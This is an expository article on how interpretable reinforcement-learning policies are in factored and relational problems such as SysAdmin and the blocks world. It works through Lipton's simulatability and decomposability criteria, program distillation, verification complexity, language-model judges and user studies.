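# Simulatability and decomposability of relational and factored reinforcement-learning policies

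## Markov decision processes, factored states and relational states

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. At each step it observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It tries to learn a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. A policy can be a table, a list of if-then rules or a neural network with millions of parameters, and people can follow some of these forms far more easily than others. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) argues that people need interpretable policies in medicine or autonomous driving because they must inspect a policy before they deploy it.

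The word "interpretable" appears regularly in work on factored and relational problems. In a factored problem, each situation is described by a list of variables, such as whether each machine in a network is working. In a relational problem, each situation is described by objects and the relations among them, such as which block stands on which. Both are ways of representing a Markov decision process.

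### States, policies and values

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, define a Markov decision process (MDP) by four components: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, the past does not help predict the next one. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model and not of the system. If the next state depends on the last three, the modeller can combine all three into one larger state so that the assumption holds.

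A policy $\pi$ gives an action for each state (or, in some versions, a probability for each action). To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does in the long run, and this is the value function. It adds up the rewards that the policy can expect from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

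The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

The Q-function makes a finer distinction. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. The best attainable Q-function, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

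The optimal value of an action in a state, $Q^*$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state, and the greedy policy for $Q^*$ is optimal.

A person can also choose greedy actions using $V$, but this takes more work than using a Q-function because it requires the transition model. For each action, they must list the possible next states, weight the value of each by its probability, and add the immediate reward.

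A planning program is given $P$ and $R$, while a reinforcement-learning program must learn without them, from the transitions and rewards it experiences. The classic method, Q-learning, turns the Bellman equation into an update. After each step, it moves the estimate of $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest current estimate for any action in the new state.

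### Factored states and the SysAdmin problem

The simplest way to write down an MDP is to name every state and fill in a table. Boutilier and colleagues call this kind of state space flat. It quickly becomes unmanageable, as Guestrin and colleagues show with a problem that is now a standard test case, known as SysAdmin.

A system administrator looks after $n$ computers in a ring. Each is either up or down. At every step the administrator earns money for each machine that is up, and may reboot one machine or do nothing, so there are $n+1$ actions. A machine that is up has a small chance of failing, and the chance rises sharply if its neighbour is down. In the one-way version of the ring only one neighbour matters: machine 2 depends on machine 1, machine 3 on machine 2, and so on round to machine 1, which depends on the last. Guestrin and colleagues give these probabilities that machine $i$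 will be up at the next step:

| Neighbour now | Machine $i$ now | The administrator reboots $i$ | The administrator does not reboot $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 1 | 0.95 |
| down | up | 1 | 0.475 |
| up | down | 1 | 0.0475 |
| down | down | 1 | 0.0238 |

In the right-hand column, a neighbour that is down halves the chance, and a machine that is down has a twentieth of the chance of one that is up, so failures mostly persist without a reboot.

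Ten machines have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ joint states. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) gives the same count for ten computers in a line. A flat transition model needs a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 entries, more than a million, for each of the 11 actions. But the table above fully describes a single machine, so ten such tables, with eight numbers each, describe the whole network. An eleventh machine would double the number of states and quadruple the size of every matrix, but it would add only one table to the factored description.

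The device that makes this exact is the dynamic Bayesian network. It is a diagram with two columns of nodes. The left column has one node for each variable now, and the right column has one for the same variable at the next step. An arrow runs from a left-hand node to a right-hand node wherever the present value of one variable directly affects the next value of the other. The variables at the tails of the arrows into a node are its parents, and each right-hand node carries a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In the one-way ring every machine has two parents, itself and its neighbour. The probability of a complete transition is the product of the local ones:

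$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x'_i \mid \text{parents of } x'_i,\, a)$$

Suppose that only machine 2 of four is down and the administrator reboots it. Machines 1 and 4 are up and so are their neighbours, so each stays up with probability 0.95. Machine 2 is certain to come back up. Machine 3 is up but its neighbour, machine 2, is down, so it stays up with probability 0.475. The probability that all four are up at the next step is $0.95 \times 1 \times 0.475 \times 0.95$, or about 0.43. If the administrator does nothing, machine 2 comes back up with probability 0.0475 instead of 1, and the probability that all four are up falls to about 0.02.

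The saving also occurs without rings and with variables that take more than two values. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot whose state has six variables: its location (five values), the tidiness of a lab (five values), and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. This gives 400 states, so the matrix for one action has 160,000 entries. When the robot only moves from room to room, each variable depends only on its own previous value, and the tables need 66 numbers: 25 for each five-valued variable and 4 for each of the others. Boutilier and colleagues call this an extreme case because the variables do not interact at all. Usually they interact a little. Kearns and Koller, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, describe a weak form of decoupling in which a robot's next position may depend on its current position, velocity and orientation, but not on what it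 is carrying.

The decoupling holds for one step at a time. If machine 1 fails, machine 2 is at risk at the next step and machine 3 at the step after that, and the failure can eventually reach the whole ring. Guestrin and colleagues make the same point about a factory, where one faulty cell early in the production line may eventually affect everything downstream. Because the value function covers many steps, it can depend on all the variables together even when every local table is tiny, so a compact description of the problem does not guarantee a compact solution.

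The details of SysAdmin vary between papers, which matters when comparing results. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025), the ten machines form a two-way ring, so each has three parents (itself and both neighbours) and its table has eight rows for each action instead of four. Some versions also penalise each reboot.

### Relational states and the blocks world

In the factored version of SysAdmin, each machine has its own variable and its own table, and the notation does not show that the ten tables are identical. Relational descriptions can express such repetition. Their usual test case is the blocks world, an old planning problem that researchers now also use to test how well language models plan.

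A few blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The only action is to move a clear block onto the table or onto another clear block. Suppose there are three blocks, with $b$ on $c$, and $a$ and $c$ on the table. The state is a set of facts:

on(b,c), on(c,table), on(a,table), clear(a), clear(b)

The predicates "on" and "clear" name a relation and a property, and each has slots for objects. A predicate becomes a fact when particular objects fill its slots. If the goal is on(a,b), the action move(a,b) achieves it by removing on(a,table) and clear(b) from the state and adding on(a,b).

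Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026), in *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, define a relational MDP along these lines. States are sets of facts and actions are expressions such as move(a,b), while the transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor work as in any other MDP. In their own three-block example the reward is 99 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move, with $\gamma = 1$. (No discount is necessary if the episode ends at the goal.)

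The same rewards give a small worked case of a Q-function for the state above. Three moves are possible, and if play is perfect afterwards, their values are:

- move(a,b) reaches the goal at once and is worth 99.
- move(b,table) leaves all three blocks on the table, one move from the goal, and is worth −1 + 99 = 98.
- move(b,a) buries $a$ under $b$. Block $b$ has to come off again before $a$ can go on top of it, so the move is worth −1 − 1 + 99 = 97.

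The greedy policy picks move(a,b).

Expressions that name particular objects, like on(a,b), are ground. An expression can also contain variables, which stand for any object, and it is then lifted. With $x$, $y$ and $z$ as variables for three different blocks, the lifted description

on(x,y), on(y,table), on(z,table)

fits every state that has a stack of two and a single block beside it. There are six of those, one for each choice of upper and lower block, and the state above is the one with $x=b$, $y=c$ and $z=a$. Bankosegger and colleagues reproduce a list of three such patterns (a stack of two, all blocks on the table, a stack of three) which between them cover all 13 states of the three-block world.

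A propositional description has no variables of this kind. It names each ground fact separately, without recording that on(a,b) and on(b,c) share a relation, and represents a state as a fixed list of true and false entries. Three blocks need 12 entries: six for one block on another, three for a block on the table, and three for "clear". Adding a fourth block, $d$, increases the list to 20 entries, the possible moves from 9 to 16, and the number of states from 13 to 73. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) breaks the 73 states down into 24 single stacks, 24 stacks of three with one block beside them, 12 pairs of stacks of two, 12 states with one stack of two and two loose blocks, and one state with everything on the table. With a fifth block, there are 501 states.

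Adding a fourth block adds new entries to the list and also makes some of the old definitions wrong. With three blocks, clear(a) holds whenever on(b,a) and on(c,a) are both false, but with four, on(d,a) must be false as well. A table of Q-values for the three-block world has no row for any of the 73 new states, and a function of 12 inputs cannot take 20. The lifted definition, that $x$ is clear when no block is on $x$, does not change.

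Filling in every combination of objects turns any lifted description into a propositional one, and many planners have done this as their first step. *FluCaP* (2011), which presents a planner that avoids this step, illustrates how much it can enlarge a problem. In its example, one colour pattern for a tower of four red blocks, three green and one blue corresponds to 144 ground towers, because blocks of the same colour can swap places.

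Factored and relational descriptions can be combined. Karia and Srivastava, in *Relational Abstractions for Generalized Reinforcement Learning on Symbolic Problems*, describe SysAdmin with the predicates running(x) and connected(x,y) and the action reboot(x). The predicates and action stay the same while the computers and connections vary by network, so one description covers a family of MDPs with different state spaces. Probabilities can also be lifted. Marwitz, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions*, model a town of eight people in which each person is sick with probability 0.7 during an epidemic and 0.1 otherwise. The lifted model stores this probability table once, instead of once per person as in the ground model.

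### What a claim of interpretability might mean

The same behaviour can be written in very different forms. For SysAdmin, Karia and Srivastava mention a simple policy that earns a high reward: reboot any computer that is not running, and if there is none, do nothing. With a rule for ties, such as choosing the lowest-numbered machine, one could also write this policy for a ten-machine ring as a table with 1,024 rows, or train a neural network that always gives the policy's chosen action the highest Q-value. All three would act identically in every state. If only one of them deserves to be called interpretable, then the word describes how a policy is written and not how it behaves.

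It can also describe different parts of a system. Glanois and colleagues distinguish the inputs, the model of transitions and rewards, and the policy or value function that makes the decision. When *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work in the relational tradition as providing "an interpretable representation of states and transitions", the description applies to the first two. The decision can still come from a different kind of component. For example, Karia and Srivastava's system computes readable relational features, such as the number of computers connected to a running one, and passes them to a neural network with three layers of 64 units, which returns the Q-values.

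Glanois and colleagues apply two more definite criteria to the decision itself. Simulatability is whether a person can work through the model, and decomposability is whether each part of it has a meaning. Calling a solution to a factored or relational problem interpretable can therefore mean that a person could work out its next action by hand, that each of its parts has a meaning, or only that the problem was stated in readable terms.

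## Simulatability: whether a person can work through the model

Lipton named and defined simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016, revised 2018). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, but researchers in reinforcement learning have since adopted the definition, with the state as the input and the action as the output.

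Lipton separates simulatability from two other ideas that people also call interpretability. A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a trained model, for example by pointing to similar cases, without necessarily revealing how the model works. Algorithmic transparency concerns what is understood about the training method, for example a proof that training a linear model always ends at the same solution.

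Lipton concedes that the word "reasonable" is subjective, but says readers can disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude because human cognition is so limited. One reader might give up after twenty steps and another after two thousand, but neither will do a million multiplications.

### Model size and inference cost

In a decision tree, each internal node tests the input, and the result determines the next node, until the path ends at a leaf that gives the output. In a full tree ten tests deep, a person works through 10 tests to reach an output, but the whole tree contains 1,023. In a full tree twenty tests deep, a person works through 20, but the tree contains more than a million. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and one based on the computation needed for a single output.

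One SysAdmin policy reboots the lowest-numbered machine that is down. Written as a table for ten machines, it has 1,024 rows, though a person uses only one per decision. Written as a list of rules (if machine 1 is down, reboot it; otherwise, if machine 2 is down, reboot that; and so on), it has only ten tests, and a decision takes at most ten.

In a neural network, nearly every weight contributes to every output, so the work needed for one decision grows in step with the size of the whole model. A decision in a tree requires following only one path. Karia and Srivastava's network for relational problems has three layers of 64 units, with 8,192 weights between those layers alone. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost 23 hours to use each of those weights once.

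But a network can also be small. One with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four units and four outputs has 64 weights and 12 biases. A patient person could do the 64 multiplications in about ten minutes. The network is more simulatable than the ten-deep tree in terms of model size, because it fits on half a page and the tree's 1,023 tests do not. But the tree takes far less work to run, since each decision needs only 10 comparisons.

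For this reason, Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network. Glanois and colleagues apply the point to reinforcement learning, noting that a very deep tree may not be simulatable while a network with a few hidden nodes may be. A claim that a policy is simulatable "because it is a tree" is therefore incomplete unless the person making it says how large the tree is and which of the two measures they mean.

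Value functions add more work. With a Q-function, one decision for ten machines takes 11 evaluations. With $V$, a person has to evaluate the possible next states instead. After a reboot, each of the other nine machines may be up or down, so there are 512 possible next states for each of the ten reboots and 1,024 for doing nothing, a total of 6,144 values to look up or compute. Some forms of $V$ allow shortcuts, but in general a short formula for $V$ does not make the greedy policy easy to follow.

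### One action, an episode or the environment's response

A supervised model only has to produce an output, but a policy's output changes the state, and the policy then has to act again. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. One can divide simulation in a similar way, and a person who can work out a single action may be unable to work out the sequence.

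Take the one-way ring of four machines again, with only machine 2 down. Working out the action takes a moment: machine 1 is up, machine 2 is down, so the administrator reboots machine 2. What will the administrator do at the step after that? It depends on which machines have failed in the meantime. Machines 1 and 4 stay up with probability 0.95 and machine 3 with 0.475, which gives:

| Next action | When it happens | Probability |
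|---|---|---|
| Reboot machine 1 | machine 1 has failed | 0.05 |
| Reboot machine 3 | machine 1 is up, machine 3 has failed | 0.50 |
| Reboot machine 4 | only machine 4 has failed | 0.02 |
| Do nothing | all four are up | 0.43 |

The policy supplies only the first column. The probabilities come from the transition model, so a person who had memorized the policy but never seen that model could not say that machine 3 is the most likely to need a reboot next. In the blocks world, each move has a deterministic effect, so a person can follow an episode to its end by alternating between the policy and the rules of the game. Whether someone can simulate an episode therefore depends on both the policy and the environment.

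One simple model can match a policy's actions more often than another and still earn less reward over an episode. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained simple models to copy the decisions of neural-network policies. In one case, on LunarLander (a simulated landing craft with four engine commands), a decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states, and a logistic regression (one weighted sum per action) did so in 73%. Yet the tree earned only 45.6% of the network's reward over an episode, while the logistic regression earned 198.4%. The network in this case was weak, which left room for a copy to beat it.

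Glanois and colleagues say that a whole reinforcement-learning system would be simulatable only if it had simple inputs, a simple account of what it prefers, a simple way of deciding, and possibly a simple transition model. Because practical problems rarely offer all of these, they think applying the criterion to the whole system yields no interesting insight, and they recommend applying it to each component. A system might have opaque inputs but a simulatable reward and policy, or the reverse.

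SysAdmin supports this advice. The policy is a single sentence and each machine's transition table has a few rows, so a person can easily use either one. But nobody could work out by hand the probabilities of all 1,024 states of a ten-machine ring after ten steps. A verdict on the whole system would have to be "not simulatable", which would hide how simple its parts are.

### Inference time and file size as substitutes for human effort

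Lipton's definition refers to a person, and experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) restated simulatability as the time a human needs to compute a model's output, and wrote that researchers had no tools for comparing, say, a tree with a program. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures that don't require people. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a stand-in for the computation needed for inference, and the number of bytes the policy occupies as a stand-in for model size.

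They distilled neural-network policies that others had already trained into smaller policies of four kinds: linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (in which a test may combine several features in a weighted sum) and small neural networks. Varying the sizes of the trees and networks gave 15 classes. Across 16 environments, this produced roughly 40,000 policies: about 35,000 for classic control tasks such as balancing a pole, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games in a version that describes the objects on the screen instead of the pixels.

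A direct comparison of running times would be unfair, because software libraries compute a network's output with highly optimised array operations that no human reader could imitate. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python in which each operation appears on the page and runs in sequence. Their example is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Before unfolding, the program contains a single call to a prediction function. Afterwards it contains three formulas, for pushing left, not pushing and pushing right, in terms of position $p$ and velocity $v$:

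$$
\begin{aligned}
y_0 &= 0.969\,p - 30.830\,v + 0.575\\
y_1 &= -0.205\,p + 22.592\,v - 0.63\\
y_2 &= -0.763\,p + 8.237\,v + 0.054
\end{aligned}
$$

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At $p=-0.5$ and $v=0.01$ the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. If it is rolling left instead, with $v=-0.02$, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Working out each action takes six multiplications. At this position, the policy pushes in the direction the car is already moving.

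Without unfolding, policies of the same class almost always scored about the same, however many parameters they had. Once the policies were unfolded, larger ones scored worse, and the best class depended on the measure. Trees had faster inference than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

Kohler and colleagues then took the best-scoring policy of each class in each environment and compared its reward with the two measures. No class offered the best trade-off in every environment. On both measures, a network offered the best trade-off in LunarLander and a tree did in Pong. In LunarLander they could simplify the policy up to a point without losing reward, while in Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. In Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 numbers, none of the small policies reached the target score.

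To find out what makes an environment hard in this respect, they trained a statistical model to predict the two measures from features of the environment. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for inference time and 36% for size, more than any other feature. The next most important features for size all concerned reward, such as the margin by which the original network exceeded the target score (17%). The number of state variables matters partly because every extra input adds a multiplication to each formula in a linear policy. Still, the result suggests that the choice of state variables may matter more than the choice between trees and networks.

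Kohler and colleagues also added up inference time over whole episodes, because an operator who follows a policy has to compute an action at every step until the task ends. The trade-offs stayed the same. But in some tasks, such as Acrobot, the length of the episode depends on the policy, so finishing sooner also reduces the operator's total work.

Kohler and colleagues use seconds and bytes to represent human effort, but they did not time any people. Their evidence is that the measures lead to conclusions other researchers had already reached. Trees have shorter inference times than networks, which agrees with user studies of classifiers. Networks can be smaller than trees, which agrees with Lipton, but this is much weaker support because Lipton argued the point without measuring it.

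Machine time probably understates the advantage of a tree, because a processor multiplies two numbers about as easily as it compares them. A person sees at a glance that −0.58 is less than −0.05, but needs paper to multiply 22.592 by 0.0137. Byte counts can even rank programs in the wrong order, since replacing `s[1]` with `velocity` throughout a program makes the file larger but the program easier to read.

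Measuring size in bytes after unfolding creates a worse problem for relational policies, because it penalises lifted rules for the repetition they avoid. The rule "Reboot any machine that is down" contains an implicit loop over machines. Unfolding replaces the loop with one test per machine, so the file for a hundred machines is about ten times as long as the file for ten. A person also has more checking to do when there are more machines, but the rule to read is still one sentence long. All 16 environments describe the state by a fixed list of numbers, but Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that an unfolded policy's size would vary from step to step if the policy had loops whose length depended on the state.

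Later work has not settled the comparison between classes that Kohler and colleagues left open. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on the same distillation method but considers only trees, because their hierarchical rules are said to match human reasoning, and prunes them to make them easier to read. Pruning is a sensible way to reduce model size, but the paper assumes that trees compare well with other classes instead of testing this.

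### Verification cost and language-model judges

Interpretability can also be measured without experiments on people, by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about a model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question is in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second.

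The SysAdmin policy can illustrate their questions. In this example, the output is whether the administrator reboots machine 3. Machines 1 and 2 are up and machine 3 is down, so the answer is yes.

- How few inputs must change to alter the output? One is enough, for instance if machine 1 goes down.
- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output? The states of machines 1, 2 and 3, since the other seven make no difference.
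- If one knows only that machine 3 is down, how many of the possible states give a yes? There are 128 out of 512, because machines 1 and 2 must be up and the other seven are free.

These are easy to answer here because the policy is a short rule list. Barceló and colleagues proved how the difficulty grows in the worst case for three classes. Decision diagrams are a generalisation of decision trees in which branches may merge again, and a perceptron is a single weighted sum with a threshold:

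| Question | Decision diagrams (free binary) | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the output | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Number of states with a positive output | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Problems solvable in polynomial time are tractable. Computer scientists believe that the other three classes are progressively harder, in the order NP, $\Sigma_2^p$, #P, and every known method for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Networks are never easier than diagrams or perceptrons and are usually harder, which matches common opinion. Diagrams are easier on one question and perceptrons on another, so again neither is easier overall.

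Barceló and colleagues do not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability. It differs from simulatability because their questions concern many inputs at once, whereas simulating a model means working out one output, which is easy for a computer in all three classes. Safety engineers often ask questions about many inputs. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) gives the example of checking that a car never accelerates above a set limit when a person is within five metres.

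The same paper shows why trees are convenient for such checks. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. A program can compute all the boxes in one pass through the tree and test each against the forbidden outputs, so the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of variables. A computer could therefore quickly check a million-node tree that no person could read, so fast verification, though valuable, does not imply that anyone can simulate the policy.

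Kohler and colleagues compared verification time with their own two measures by running 500 random queries per environment. Verification time rose steeply as the policies became slower and larger. They tested only neural networks, because trees require different verification software, and the running times would not be comparable. The experiment therefore does not show whether verification time ranks trees and networks as a human reader would.

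*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses a language model in place of a human reader. One copy of the model receives a policy written as a program and explains it in plain language. A second copy receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. A third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon, so that the first copy cannot dictate the code line by line. The score measures how closely the best of five reconstructions matches the original program's behaviour.

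Bashir and colleagues tested the score on 30 policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. A computer wrote 20 of the policies and people wrote 10. The team then padded the programs with lines that had no effect, adding 10 or 23 lines to the computer-written policies and 38 or 71 to the human-written ones. As they had predicted, scores fell as the padding grew. The score compares how two programs behave, but Kohler and colleagues describe it as a perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. Their other objection, that querying language models is too inefficient for large experiments, does apply.

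Padding makes a program longer without making its strategy more complicated, so the experiment mainly tests how sensitive the score is to program length. The score also depends on the judge, which was GPT-4. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have far more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program. A stronger model might handle padding that misled GPT-4, and the scores would then rise even if people found the programs no easier. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

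### Experiments with people

User studies in this area measure different abilities. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers routinely leave people out of their evaluations, or ask them only how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. They call for measuring what people can do.

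Predicting a policy's next action is one such measure, but people can do it without seeing the policy. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants saw examples of what a policy did in some states and predicted its actions in others. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), participants read plain English explanations that a language model had written from a single path through a distilled decision tree. They predicted future actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful for this as explanations by a human expert.

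In one of their examples, a simulated rescue engineer moves east, which fits both a plan to explore every room first and a plan to clear rubble as soon as it appears. The two plans lead to different next actions, so the move alone is a poor guide to what the engineer will do next. An explanation that mentions only unexplored rooms suggests that the engineer is following the first plan. This helps people anticipate behaviour, but it is not evidence of simulatability in Lipton's sense, because they rely on a summary and do not carry out the policy's calculations.

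To test whether people can work through a model, a study has to give them the model itself. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* reports a study of this kind with 34 people. Its policies are trees with a short formula at each leaf. In one policy for LunarLander, a leaf applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. It sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engine to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. At an angle of 0.1, the settings are 0.41 and 0.48. To work these out, a person makes three comparisons, two multiplications, one addition and one subtraction.

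The participants worked with policies for driving in simulated traffic. Each saw a policy as a tree, as a paragraph of text with the same rules, and as a neural network, and computed its output for three different inputs in each form. Each output had two parts, acceleration and lane change, giving six answers to score per form. Participants computed outputs more accurately with the tree than with the network ($p<0.05$). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable ($p<0.001$). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly.

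Participants did not improve with practice. They were most accurate and fastest on the first attempt, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first inputs came from easier traffic situations. Seeing a picture of the traffic did not help significantly either, which makes sense if they were doing arithmetic and did not need to know what the numbers meant.

The study is direct evidence that people can simulate some tree policies more easily than some networks. It did not vary the size of the trees, so it does not show how deep a tree must be before the advantage disappears. Size does affect performance, but longer formulas also require more arithmetic from the reader. In LunarLander, where a score above 200 counts as success, an eight-leaf tree averaged 190 with one variable in each formula, 258 with two, and 301 with all eight, slightly more than a network with 68,610 parameters.

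Two more recent studies used MsPacman, an Atari maze game. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning received a decision tree and descriptions of game states, and worked out which action the tree would choose. Qian and colleagues (2026) report the same task with 50 participants and four questions. They chart the answers to each question separately but do not report overall accuracy. Neither study compared different kinds of model.

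The task was short. In one question from the 2026 paper, feature 12 is 6,892.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 2 is 6,187.5. The corresponding thresholds in the 2025 paper's tree are about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695. Each value is below its threshold, so the path leads to action 7 after three comparisons.

These values do not fit the tree that Qian and colleagues say they used. The example path in that tree first tests feature 13 against 0.81, then feature 7 against 1.97 and feature 11 against 20.08, but the questions give no value for feature 13. The participants appear to have worked through the earlier tree. Even if they saw the newer one, Qian and colleagues had pruned it to three levels for readability, and the rewards in the paper are for the full tree. So the study provides no evidence that people can simulate the policy whose performance it reports.

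The task requires little understanding. The 16 features in these trees come from a neural network that processes the screen image, and they have no names. A participant can correctly conclude that the policy chooses action 7 without knowing whether feature 12 is related to a ghost, a wall or a pellet.

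## Decomposability: whether each part of the model has a meaning

The MsPacman trees lack decomposability, the second of Lipton's criteria. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node in a medical decision tree describable in plain words, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a linear model, one could describe each weight as the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome.

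Decomposability requires each input to be understandable, which excludes many otherwise simple models. Lipton rules out some models with anonymous or highly engineered features, because a threshold on a feature can't be understood if the feature itself is unexplained. Every node in the MsPacman trees fails for this reason.

Lipton also warns against trusting weights just because they look intuitive. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may have a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. (People at high risk are presumably more likely to get vaccinated.) The weight is easy to describe in both models, but the two descriptions contradict each other.

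### Tests and weights in a policy, forecasts in a value function

In the rule "if machine 1 is down, reboot it", the input is a fact about a machine, the calculation is a yes-or-no test, and the output is something an administrator can do. Numerical thresholds are less clear. Suppose a driving policy brakes when the gap to the next car falls below 12.4 metres. Anyone can read this test, but the number has a meaning if it is the car's stopping distance and not if it is just the value training happened to end on.

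Weights in a policy can mislead in another way. In the MountainCar policy from the previous section, the score for pushing left gives velocity a weight of −30.830. It is tempting to conclude that moving right counts against pushing left. But the policy only compares scores, so adding $100v$ to all three would make this weight positive and leave every action unchanged. The difference between two scores is more informative. Subtracting the score for left from the score for right gives

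$$y_2 - y_0 = -1.732\,p + 39.067\,v - 0.521$$

At position $p=-0.5$, this is positive whenever $v$ is above about −0.009, so the policy prefers pushing right to pushing left unless the car is rolling left faster than that. The weights have a clear meaning together but not individually.

A value function may take the same named variables as inputs, but its output is a forecast. If moves are deterministic and there is no discounting, a person can decode that forecast. In the three-block example, a value of 98 means that the goal is two moves away.

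SysAdmin is harder. Take one machine whose neighbour is always up, and suppose that it earns 1 per step while it is up, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the administrator never reboots it, the earlier probabilities give

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\text{up}) &= 1 + 0.9\,[\,0.95\,V(\text{up}) + 0.05\,V(\text{down})\,]\\
V(\text{down}) &= 0.9\,[\,0.0475\,V(\text{up}) + 0.9525\,V(\text{down})\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is about 7.6 for up and 2.3 for down. If the administrator reboots the machine at every step, the values are 10 and 9. Being up rather than down is therefore worth 5.3 under the first policy and 1 under the second. This difference also depends on the discount factor, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the 5.3 shrinks to 1.8.

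A linear value function might give "this machine is up" a weight of 5.3. The weight is the extra discounted income to expect if the machine is up. Nobody can check it by looking at the machine, because it depends on what the administrator will do later. Explicit value functions can also be hard to learn in relational problems. Glanois and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the policy supplying the examples for a Q-function keeps changing during training, and they give it as a reason why one might learn the policy directly.

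### The other meaning of "decomposable"

Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a system decomposable if it breaks into subsystems that behave almost independently in the short run and affect one another only in aggregate in the long run. This structural decomposition can apply to a problem (its states, actions, transitions and rewards) or to a solution (its policy, value function or learned model).

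Mohan and colleagues place methods on a spectrum. It starts with a single latent representation, a set of numbers that a network has learned to use as a summary. It then moves to several separate factors, then to factors with explicit relations among them, and ends with modules that each have their own policy or value function. They note that the smaller components are easier to analyse and understand than the whole system. However, a component can still be hard to understand.

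A problem can have a structural decomposition even when its parts have no known meaning. Suppose a network learns from camera images to summarize a server room in ten numbers, and each number's next value depends only on its own current value and that of one other number. The problem splits as neatly as the one-way ring in SysAdmin, but the seventh number might track a machine, a flickering light or some mixture of the two.

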